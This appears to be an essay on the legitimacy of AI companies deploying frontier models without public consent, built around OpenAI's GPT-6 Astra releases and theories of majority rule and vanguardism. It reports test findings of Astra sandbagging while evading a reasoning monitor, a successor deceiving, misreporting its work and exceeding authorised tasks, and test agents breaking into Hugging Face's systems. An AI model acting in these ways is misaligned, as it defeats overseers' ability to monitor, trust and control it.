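# Whether small expert groups may deploy powerful technology without majority consent

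## Who decides on release, and what consent means

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build these systems, and a small number of people inside each company decide when to release a system, who may use it and whether to hold it back. These deployment decisions affect people who never bought the product and may never have heard of it. Political philosophers have argued for centuries over whether a minority with better knowledge may decide for everyone else, and the same dispute has arisen over nuclear power and genetically modified crops. In AI, the dispute now concerns particular models and their release dates. A good first example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, released in September 2026.

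### The Astra releases

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The term "critical" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a set of rules the company wrote for itself. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The framework exists to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses,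 so by the company's own standard the risk extended far beyond its customers.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, cited both events as reasons for slowing down. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on August 28.

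Four days later, OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026). The company now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in-house experts had the model try to break into a widely used, hardened browser without hints. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, though against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official version. In separate tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results supported different conclusions, and OpenAI adopted the more worrying one.

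On September 3 OpenAI released Astra broadly but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and, later, vetted security workers in an access programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that require a proof-of-concept exploit (working code that shows an attacker could use a flaw), Astra completes 2.4% in its ordinary form and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

OpenAI also published weaknesses. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its reasoning reveals. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one test, compared with nearly all for Sol. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Releasing Astra may well have been reasonable, since it did better than Sol in tests of whether it respected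 safety restrictions, but in doing so OpenAI decided how much risk other people should carry.

Then, on September 28, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". On November 5, OpenAI released a specialised model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, seven weeks after the shelving and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After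 Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), just days before the stock-market debut of OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

### Six decisions and who took them

The word "release" lumps together several decisions. OpenAI decided to train Astra, let its own staff use it, give a few outsiders access to more of its capabilities, give everyone else a limited version, keep the weights private, and withhold the next model. Someone could think the company was entitled to make some of these decisions alone but not others.

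Training puts outsiders at risk even before a model is released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test for OpenAI, not serving a customer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) splits a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A public vote on external deployment would come too late to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

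OpenAI made the training decisions itself. It wrote new security requirements, judged that it had met them and restarted the paused run. Its staff decide on even the smallest stoppages. When the monitoring system raises its highest alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the August slowdown. The framework's 2025 text is stricter, requiring OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all development. In August it had not yet concluded that Astra met the threshold, and by September 1 it had reached that conclusion but considered the safeguards good enough.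 That reading of the rule may be correct, but OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it and judged its own compliance.

OpenAI also set the conditions for internal use. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to go through a period of restricted use and pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as people intend and stays within its limits.

Limiting release to a few users is mostly the cautious option, but it also makes OpenAI the judge of who counts as a defender. The company's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. CNA reported that OpenAI sent 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the people who maintain Linux. The maintainers benefited, but they also took on a lot of urgent work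 because of someone else's decision.

OpenAI says its top leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for the broad release, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group drew on an internal report on the safeguards. Under the framework, leadership may reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

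OpenAI consulted many outsiders, nearly all of them specialists in AI, security or biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation, tested Astra's abilities in biology. Four private organisations tried to break the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that would help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time, could not complete part of its testing and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. OpenAI's leaders weighed the testers' findings and made the decision themselves.

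The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it, and alter it, without the developer. OpenAI encrypted Astra's and tightened access to them. A developer can switch off a service, but it cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so of the six decisions, publication would ask the most of one company's judgement. (People who favour open weights have an answer: publication takes control out of the company's hands, and one company's control is the very thing in dispute.)

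Apparently no law required public approval of any of this. OpenAI based the release on its framework, which is company policy. In August it had promised to work with government agencies on testing the model, which is less than asking their permission. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, claims that governments have no regulatory framework for assessing a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. This is a commentator's claim, not a survey of statutes, and laws do put other duties on developers. Still, if governments had no power to approve the release, it is hard to see how the public could have had any.

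### Legitimacy, justification and authority

Jackson thinks OpenAI seems to have made the right call on GPT-6.1 Astra, but finds it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI is making the call at all. This complaint is about legitimacy, which is whether the decider had the right to make the decision for others. Whether there are good enough reasons for the decision is a separate question of justification.

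A good decision can be illegitimate. Suppose an engineer with no official post notices a crack in a town's bridge and padlocks the bridge overnight. She is correct about the crack, and closing the bridge saves lives, but she still has no right to close a public road.

A bad decision can be legitimate, too. If a properly elected town council, acting within its powers, hears the evidence and votes to keep the bridge open, it was entitled to make that decision even if the bridge falls. Many people would forgive the engineer for acting alone, since the danger was immediate and the council was asleep, but they would be slower to forgive her if she kept the key and went on deciding each morning who may cross.

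Authority is the power to give others a duty to comply. The council has it, because drivers must stay off the bridge when the council closes it. OpenAI has very little. Apart from setting terms that its users accept, it ordered nobody to do anything when it released Astra. A defender of the company could therefore argue that legitimacy is a standard for governments, which command people, and doesn't apply to a firm launching a product. A reader of Jackson's article made a somewhat similar point, writing that OpenAI created the model and so only OpenAI can decide not to release it.

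The reply has some force for withholding a product, since that leaves other people roughly where they were, without a benefit they may have had no claim to. It has much less force for release. Nobody has to obey Astra, but the people who run a hospital's computers must defend them in a world where it is available, whether or not they wanted it released. It therefore makes sense to ask what right anyone had to make a decision that others must live with, even if nobody was ordered to do anything.

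The right to withhold one model also doesn't settle who should decide about the next. Jackson mostly worries that the same firm will face the same choice again, with users promising to switch to Anthropic if it delays, and that trailing competitors may have even stronger reasons to hurry.

### Kinds of consent

One way to gain the right to decide for other people is to have their consent. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of consent, and not all of them justify the same things.

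Express consent is agreement stated in speech, in writing or by a vote. Astra's users give something like it when they accept OpenAI's terms. If an attacker uses Astra to break into a bank, the bank's customers have not given any such consent.

Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from silence or conduct. The chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects to a new date, nobody speaks, and the date moves. This works because everyone heard the question, knew that silence would count as agreement, and could easily have objected. The idea is harder to defend when those conditions fail. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that a person who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule, when he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Billions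 of people kept using the internet after OpenAI's announcement of August 7. Few of them can have known that there was anything to object to, and giving up networked life altogether would be a drastic way to refuse, though less drastic than jumping into the sea.

Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated conditions. A surgeon can rightly rely on it to operate on an unconscious patient, who would agree but cannot be asked. But someone who drives away a man's car and leaves a fair price has taken it without his consent, even if he would have sold it for that amount. On this argument, the fact that people would agree to a decision is a reason to think it good, but does not by itself give anyone the right to make it. Some philosophers disagree, holding that what people would accept under fair conditions is the proper test of legitimacy, since actual consent to large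 public arrangements hardly ever exists.

For Astra, any sensible statement of the conditions would include knowing the risks, but people asked to consent before September 3 would have needed facts that OpenAI had not yet published, and some that it thought unsafe to publish at all. OpenAI published the system card on the day of the launch. Six days later it revised the section on alignment to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI keeps a fuller report on the safeguards internal because parts of it could help attackers.

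It also matters whose consent is required. If every affected person must agree, any one of them can veto a release, and among billions of people somebody will. That rule would block every frontier AI system, along with ordinary projects such as airports. Majority consent requires only that more than half of a defined public agree through a recognised procedure. If 100 million people vote on Astra and 51 million say yes, the majority has consented, but the release exposes the 49 million who refused to the same risks as everybody else. Majority consent therefore needs a further argument for why the vote binds those who lost it, perhaps that the procedure gave each of them an equal say. It also requires a choice between very different electorates, such as OpenAI's customers, American voters or, on what theorists call the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests the decision affects.

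No such vote preceded the release of September 3, and people disagree about how much that matters. On the populist view, a decision this important is legitimate only if the majority has agreed to it, so OpenAI had no right to release Astra, however good its safeguards were. On the vanguard view, a minority that understands the stakes better may act for the public before the public agrees. People who hold this view could accept both the release and the later shelving, provided that OpenAI's experts did understand the stakes better and were acting for the public and not for the company's market position. On the deliberative view, a decision's legitimacy depends on whether it survives informed reasoning among the people it binds, or a fair sample of them. Astra's release never faced that test, because the people who weighed its risks were OpenAI's leaders and the specialists they chose. On the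 delegation view, experts may decide if the public's institutions have given them limited power that can be contested and withdrawn. Astra's release is a problem on this view because the advisory group, the leadership and the board committee got their power over it from the company.

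## The populist view, that the majority must agree first

The populist view has a slightly unfortunate name, since most people now hear "populist" as a word for a kind of politician.

### Populism as a style and as a theory

Carroll, in *The Prospects of Populism*, observes that "populist" has become a term of abuse. Americans often call Donald Trump's supporters populists, and those supporters called Bernie Sanders one. Political scientists try to be more exact. Cas Mudde describes populism as a thin set of ideas that pits a pure people against a corrupt elite and holds that politics should express the people's general will. Jan-Werner Müller stresses populist leaders' claim that they alone truly represent the people. In his account, they treat their opponents as outsiders to the real people, which makes populism hostile to pluralism from the start. Mueller (2019), a different scholar, thinks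 in *The Meaning of Populism* that populism needs no separate commitment of that sort, only two general principles about how elections make authority legitimate.

The American political scientist William Riker used the word differently. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), it names a theory of what voting is for. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) quotes the theory's two parts: what the people want as a single body ought to be policy, and the people are free when their wishes are law. Someone who has never addressed a rally could believe this, and a demagogue might abandon it after losing a vote. The populist view of AI releases is populist in Riker's sense, so someone can hold it without thinking that OpenAI's staff are corrupt or even wrong about Astra.

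In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) finds that the populism Riker attacks changes over the course of his book, taking three forms. In one, citizens vote on what would serve the common good, and the majority tends to find the right answer. In another, the vote gives the one correct summary of what people prefer. In the most modest, different voting rules give different summaries, but the result counts as the people's will because the people adopted the rule that produced it. All three assume that a popular will exists, but the strongest argument for majority consent does not need that assumption.

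### The argument from political equality

Even if everyone had read Astra's system card, people would still disagree about whether OpenAI should release the model, because they would differ on whether better defences for hospitals are worth the risk of better tools for attacking them. They can't all get what they want, because a person who would rather live in a world without Astra can't do so once OpenAI has sold it to somebody else.

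The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls this predicament, in which people disagree about something important but still need a common decision, the circumstances of politics. In *Law and Disagreement*, he argues that majority decision gives equal weight to each person's view, and that this is "a way of respecting persons" (quoted in Eisgruber, *Democracy and Disagreement*, 2002). A company that acts on its own judgement may study other people's views, but it gives them no such weight in its decision.

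People also disagree about who understands the matter best, so somebody would have to settle that disagreement before the decision could go to the experts. Waldron (2014), in *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*, observes that appeal judges settle their disagreements by majority vote, even though they are as expert as anyone in their field. He sorts the usual defences of majority decision into arguments from efficiency, from the majority's chance of being right, and from fairness. The argument from equality is about fairness, so it can hold even if majorities are often mistaken.

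Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that people who share a common world all have interests in how it is arranged, and that everyone's judgement leans towards their own interests and experience, often without their noticing. Even experts who sincerely mean to serve everybody will tend to judge the common good from their own position. People therefore need to be able to see for themselves that others are treating them as equals, and an equal vote is a form of equal treatment that everyone can see. This argument applies to OpenAI's leaders even if they are not greedy, because their judgement will tend to reflect the interests and experience of people who spend their lives building AI.

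Majority rule is not the only way to give voters an equal say. A lottery among them would give each an equal chance of deciding, and a unanimity rule would give each a veto. The mathematician Kenneth May supplied much of the missing argument for majority rule in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), where he proved that only majority rule meets four conditions for a choice between two options.

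Take a vote on whether OpenAI may release a model. Each voter *i* casts a vote *v*ᵢ, which is +1 for release and −1 for withholding. A decision rule is a function *f* that turns any set of votes into +1 (release), −1 (withhold) or 0 (a tie). Majority rule adds up the votes and takes the sign of the total:

*f*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = sign(*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ)

The four conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out, are these:

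- *Universal domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible set of votes, however divided the voters are.
- *Anonymity.* It doesn't matter who cast which vote. If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a hospital porter swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality.* The rule favours neither answer. If every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness.* If some voters move towards release and nobody moves the other way, the result never moves against release, and a tie becomes a decision to release.

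An example with 100 voters shows why only majority rule meets these conditions. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the vote is 50 to 50 and everybody switches sides, the count is unchanged, so anonymity requires the same result while neutrality requires the opposite one. The result must therefore be a tie, which is its own opposite. If one person then switches to release, positive responsiveness breaks the tie, so release wins at 51 to 49 and with any larger majority. Neutrality means that the same holds for withholding.

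The theorem also shows which conditions each rival rule fails. A rule that lets one fixed person's ballot decide the outcome, regardless of the other votes, fails anonymity, and theorists call it a dictatorship. The term is technical, but OpenAI's release of Astra comes close to fitting it, with the company's leadership in place of the one person. Giving security researchers extra votes would also fail anonymity.

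A believer in expertise can reject anonymity, and May's proof gives him no reason to accept it. For that the populist needs Waldron's or Christiano's arguments. Unequal stakes are a more awkward problem. According to the Stanford entry, Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that when some voters have more to gain or lose than others, total welfare is highest if each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. The people who defend a bank's computers have more at stake in Astra than someone who keeps his savings in cash. A populist can answer that when the danger is thousands of deaths, hardly anyone knows in advance who will die, so the stakes are more nearly equal than in most votes. This answer works better for catastrophes than for ordinary cybercrime.

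### Who makes the demand of AI companies

Several writers and campaigners have pressed something like the populist view on AI developers, but few of them ask for a majority vote.

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) want a "democratic greenlight" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They complain that public debate has covered only guardrails, meaning rules to limit the harm such a system might do, and not whether people want anyone to build it. A few people at very few companies are making that choice, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". They add that a company's board of directors cannot represent the societies that AGI would change. They answer the claim that the technology is coming anyway by citing human cloning as proof that societies can slow or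 stop a technology if they choose.

They also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that invites the public to comment on its model has already decided which questions are open. Even after a decision to go ahead, they think a democratic path to AGI would probably need a publicly funded developer working alongside the private ones. They say people should govern together "at least through our representatives", so a vote in a legislature would apparently satisfy them. They demand an explicit public decision before the pursuit of AGI begins, well before a finished model is released, but leave open whether a majority of citizens must make it.

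The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes its conditions for lifting the prohibition, which are "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Fortune (2025) reported the statement as a call on leading laboratories, including Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to halt. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the day of the launch, and the signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

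The signatories require both conditions, so the prohibition would remain as long as scientists were divided or the public was hostile. This requirement is populist in that the public must agree first, but a strict populist would object to letting scientists block what a majority wants.

The signatories also don't define "strong". It could mean 51% in a referendum or two thirds in a series of opinion polls, and they name no body to judge when the condition has been met. They don't seem to agree on how much the public clause matters. Bengio asked for the public to have "a much stronger say", which is less than a power of consent. Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher who signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, a description that doesn't mention the public. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers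 had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable and that the institute had, though the poll it commissioned was of Americans.

In late November 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely challenged Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had just denied wanting to surrender human free will to machines and said that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Lovely replied in his newsletter, Obsolete, that any such process would begin with whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei had already made that decision for everyone else. He was also scornful of the exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles for Anthropic's model Claude. He saw it as little more than market research because the company remained free to ignore the answers.

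Lovely then asked Amodei whether the American public, or any public, would choose to build a technology designed to replace its labour. He also asked whether any public would permit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and suggested finding out through a citizens' assembly or a "Brexit-scale referendum". In a referendum, a majority of voters could give or refuse consent. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, would only show what a small sample of the public thinks after studying the question, and nearly everyone else would have no vote.

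Lovely writes, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." His argument doesn't depend on that prediction. If companies must have consent, they are wrong to proceed without it, whatever people would have said. If they don't need consent, his guess that people would hypothetically refuse has no more authority than a company's guess that they would agree.

Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor at the University of Johannesburg, makes the clearest call for a vote in a February 2026 column for the Daily Maverick. He takes up a complaint by the technology critic Tristan Harris that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion without asking them, and concludes that "we need to put it to the vote". He admits that he has no idea what question would be on the ballot paper.

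### When the ballot has three options

Better drafting alone would not resolve Sidley's difficulty. May's theorem covers two options, and OpenAI had at least three: release Astra's full capabilities to everyone, restrict them to vetted users, or withhold the model. With three options, majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Ingham shows this with a country that could escalate a war, end it or continue as before, and the same pattern can occur with an AI release.

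Imagine 100 voters in three groups. The first group thinks either everybody or nobody should have the model, and that the worst outcome is for a company to pick a favoured few. The second group is cautious and wants as little access as possible. The third group wants to begin with vetted users but would prefer a full release to losing the model.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
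|---|---|---|---|
| 34 all-or-nothing | Release | Withhold | Restrict |
| 33 cautious | Withhold | Restrict | Release |
| 33 gradualist | Restrict | Release | Withhold |

In pairwise votes, releasing beats withholding by 67 to 33, because the gradualists side with the all-or-nothing group. Withholding beats restricting, also by 67 to 33, yet restricting beats releasing by 66 to 34. Whichever option OpenAI chooses, there is another that about two thirds of the voters prefer. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French thinker who discovered it.

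Whoever runs the vote can exploit the circle by choosing the order of the rounds, because the option that enters last always wins. If the first round sets restrict against release, restrict wins and then loses to withhold. If it sets withhold against restrict, withhold wins and then loses to release. In a single ballot for each person's favourite, release would win by 34 votes to 33 and 33, even though 66 voters prefer restrict to release.

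A better voting system would not entirely remove the trouble. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet five modest-looking requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists them. The method must accept any rankings people have, always produce an ordering without cycles, and respect unanimous preferences. It must not let one person's preferences always prevail. And the collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, so opinions about withholding can't affect the choice between release and restriction.

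Riker concluded that the will of the people is usually a fiction. The result of a vote depends on the voting rule as well as the voters, and politicians can manipulate it by controlling the agenda or voting insincerely. Populism fails, he wrote, "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". He would keep elections for the more limited purpose of letting voters remove officials who have done badly. On that theory, nobody needed to consult the public about Astra, as long as voters could later remove the politicians who allowed the release.

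Several critics think Riker made far too much of a mathematical possibility. Mackie complains that Riker's book "approached the status of orthodoxy" in political science although not all social choice theorists accepted its conclusions. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie examined the dozen or so historical cases of manipulation that Riker's school had collected, and argued that in each one either the manipulation never happened or the evidence for it was very weak. Dowding considers this the best part of the book. In *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, published in Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan asks which major issues the paradox affects, and whether anyone seriously doubts that the minimum wage is popular.

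No circle can arise if the options lie along a single line and each voter likes options less the further they are from their favourite point on it. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Release, restrict and withhold look like points on a line from more access to less. If everyone saw them that way, nobody would put restriction last. The all-or-nothing group does put it last, because its members care about who gets power over the model as well as how many people can use it.

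Ingham points out that when people judge options along two or more such dimensions and tend to favour compromises, there is almost never an option that beats all the others. He finds no conclusive evidence that real majorities are free of circles, and he doubts that discussion will remove them. In the experiment he examines, discussion did bring people's preferences closer to a single line, but those preferences contained no circle to begin with. An AI release has many dimensions, including which capabilities to offer, to whom, when, and whether to publish the weights, so Riker's problem may well be real here even if it is rare elsewhere.

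Ingham has a better answer for the populist, which is to stop talking about a popular will. If a policy needs majority consent, any majority can block it by voting no, even when people's preferences don't add up to a coherent popular will. He thinks the problem is with Riker's own theory. Riker would have to call a country a working democracy even if only members of a privileged class stood for office and all of them agreed on policy. Voters there could remove any official, but only to install another with the same opinions. Similarly, if every serious candidate favoured letting AI companies release what they please, the right to vote officials out would give the public no control over releases.

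Majority consent is still possible on these terms, but it means less. In the example, 67 voters would agree to a full release if the only alternative were to withhold the model. OpenAI could then truthfully say that it had majority consent, even though 66 voters would have preferred restriction and had no chance to say so. Populists who want consent to mean more than this must therefore prevent the company from writing the question.

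### What a majority may decide for the rest

A majority with a real veto can also misuse it, which is the main worry in Andy Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* Masley contrasts two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed, while stopping any of them from forcing one vision of the good life on the others. Homogenising democracy assumes that the good majority shares the true values, and arranges society to fit them.

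Masley's example is a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on everything built there, the mosque will probably lose. Masley sees the same impulse in some attacks on AI. If a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and the rest don't care, he thinks it should obviously still be allowed. A reader commented on the essay that this isn't obvious to everybody, since people who want to ban fast food don't think they are breaking any democratic principle.

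Masley does not extend this tolerance to every use of AI. He thinks ordinary people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and he worries about AI imposing huge risks "that citizens never signed up for". So he and the populist disagree less than it first appears. A mosque or a neighbour's use of chatbots endangers nobody, but a model that can break into well-defended systems might endanger many people. Each of them may have a claim against being put in that danger, whatever the majority thinks.

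It is hard to decide which description fits. Companies would be inclined to call everything a product, while majorities might exaggerate the harm done by things they merely dislike, as Masley believes opponents of data centres already do. One possible threshold is the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI did not write it to settle who should vote, so it would be hard to accuse the populist of rigging it. Under that definition, the public would have a say in Astra's cyber capabilities but not in its conversational manner.

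Even on questions that belong to the public, a vote ignores how much each person cares. Dowding adapts an example of Mackie's in which nine people at a reception can have only one kind of drink. Five want beer and four are teetotal theologians, so beer wins and the theologians have nothing to drink. He argues that no change to the voting rule reliably protects them, and that a liberal would give them a special right instead. The volunteers and engineers who maintain Linux are in a similar position. The urgent repairs would still have fallen to them if a majority had voted for GPT-6 Cyber.

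In a dispute over whether judges should be able to strike down laws, Waldron (2006) answers the general charge of majority tyranny by distinguishing the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote concerns. Losing a vote is not in itself oppression, but there is a risk of tyranny when the same people are in both groups, as in Masley's town. In a vote on releasing Astra, the groups would mostly differ, because supporters and opponents would share the danger. The Linux maintainers are closer to being in both groups, and a populist could grant them protection while still requiring majority consent for everyone else.

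### Which way silence counts

So far, release and withholding have been equal options in the vote. But the populist view as usually stated puts the burden on the company, which may not release until a majority agrees. Someone could accept majority rule and reverse the burden, so that the company may release until a majority tells it to stop.

If everyone votes yes or no, requiring a majority to approve a release differs from requiring a majority to block it only in a tie. In practice, many people don't vote or have no opinion. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 favour release, 35 oppose it and 25 have no opinion. If release needs the agreement of more than half the public, it fails. If blocking it needs more than half, the release goes ahead. Under either rule, the 25 people with no opinion have in effect decided the outcome. At present, the burden falls on those who want to stop a release, and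 they have no vote on it.

This weakens the support populists can draw from May's theorem. A rule fails neutrality if it makes one option the default and requires more than half of everyone to agree to the other. May's argument favours the side with more votes, which in this example is release, by 40 to 35. The Stanford entry on social choice notes that departing from neutrality can be justified when there is a good reason to presume in favour of one side, as juries presume innocence. The populist therefore needs a separate argument for presuming against release.

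The usual argument for making caution the default is that wrongly holding a technology back is easier to repair than wrongly releasing it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left OpenAI free to release a later version, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital. But delay also harms people. In any week that defenders lacked GPT-6 Cyber, somebody else might have found the flaws in Linux first. Whether caution should be the default depends on which of these losses is larger and harder to reverse, and a majority vote will not establish that.

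A populist can require majority agreement in advance for some decisions and let others proceed until a majority objects. If a company offers a model as a service and can switch it off, a majority that objects later can still stop its use, although it cannot undo harm already done. Once the company publishes the weights, a majority's objection comes too late to stop the model's use.

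## The vanguard view, that an informed minority may act first

On the vanguard view, people who see a danger first may act for everyone else and answer for it afterwards. If the danger grows faster than the public can make up its mind, requiring majority consent could mean that nobody acts in time.

### The argument in five steps

People who reason this way seldom set the argument out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

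1. The stakes are very high. The right decision would bring great benefits or prevent a catastrophe, and the wrong one could be disastrous.
2. A small group understands those stakes much better than the public does.
3. Waiting until the public agrees would forfeit the good outcome.
4. When waiting would forfeit something that matters this much, people who understand the stakes may act without the public's agreement.
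5. So the small group may act now, and the public may judge it later.

Evidence could refute the first three steps. The fourth is a moral principle, which somebody could reject while sharing every belief about AI that Anthropic's researchers hold. The fifth includes a promise that the public will judge the group's actions later. That promise is worth little unless people will then be free to condemn those actions and able to undo them.

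In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 people who wanted to handle AI responsibly "could see clearly where the exponential was going", while most policymakers saw something closer to the latest consumer app. He compares legislatures to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He thinks AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years Congress takes to pass a law.

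This account includes high stakes, superior foresight and a public that moves too slowly. Amodei also admits that it was less clear what form the risks would take, so Anthropic foresaw that something enormous was coming without knowing exactly what to do. On policy, it took the modest position of supporting laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. But it also kept building the technology, which is the decision a vanguard argument would have to defend.

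### Plato, Lenin and Brennan

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone aboard but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, insist that nobody can teach navigation, and call the one man who understands it a useless stargazer. Plato would have philosophers rule instead, starting at about fifty, after decades of training. He worried about their motives as well as their knowledge, so he barred his guardians from owning property. He gave citizens no chance to judge the guardians at any stage. The political scientist Robert Dahl later called all rule by people with supposedly superior knowledge and virtue "guardianship".

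Vladimir Lenin wanted the knowledgeable minority to organise itself and move first. He wrote *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) while the tsar's police were jailing Russian socialists, and he aimed it at comrades who wanted to concentrate on wages and working hours. He argued that workers left to themselves would develop only "trade-union consciousness", banding together to get better terms from their employers. People who had studied the whole system would have to teach them, from outside their workplace struggles, why it had to be overthrown. Lenin wanted a tight, secret party of full-time revolutionaries to lead the movement, and he dismissed open elections inside the party as a harmful game while the police were watching. The historian Lars Lih thinks that readers have exaggerated Lenin's distrust of workers, and that Lenin expected them to respond eagerly once they heard the case.

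In *The Vanguardism Trap*, Cannon uses "vanguard" more broadly, for any trained elite that claims the power to override the untrained majority on the grounds that the stakes are too high to let them decide. He finds this pattern in Plato's philosopher-kings and in abuses of priestly authority in his own Mormon tradition. He also finds it among "rationalists", a loose movement devoted to clear thinking, many of whom want centralised control of AI in the name of safety.

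In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan argues for epistocracy, a system in which the law gives more political power to people who know more. He argues that a defendant could fairly refuse to accept the verdict of jurors who had ignored the evidence, failed to understand it or taken bribes. Brennan thinks voters also hold power over people who can't escape their decisions, so they too should have to be competent. Most voters know little about politics because one vote almost never changes a result, so studying brings hardly any reward. He considers several remedies, including giving extra votes to people who pass a test and creating a council, open to anyone who passes a harder test, that could veto laws but not make them.

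Brennan's proposals would give AI companies less help than they might expect. Such a council could have blocked the release of Astra but couldn't have authorised it, and its members would be chosen under a public rule, not by their employer. OpenAI's leaders would do well on the exam, but no exam can detect the conflict of interest created by their financial stake in the decision.

### Authority as a service

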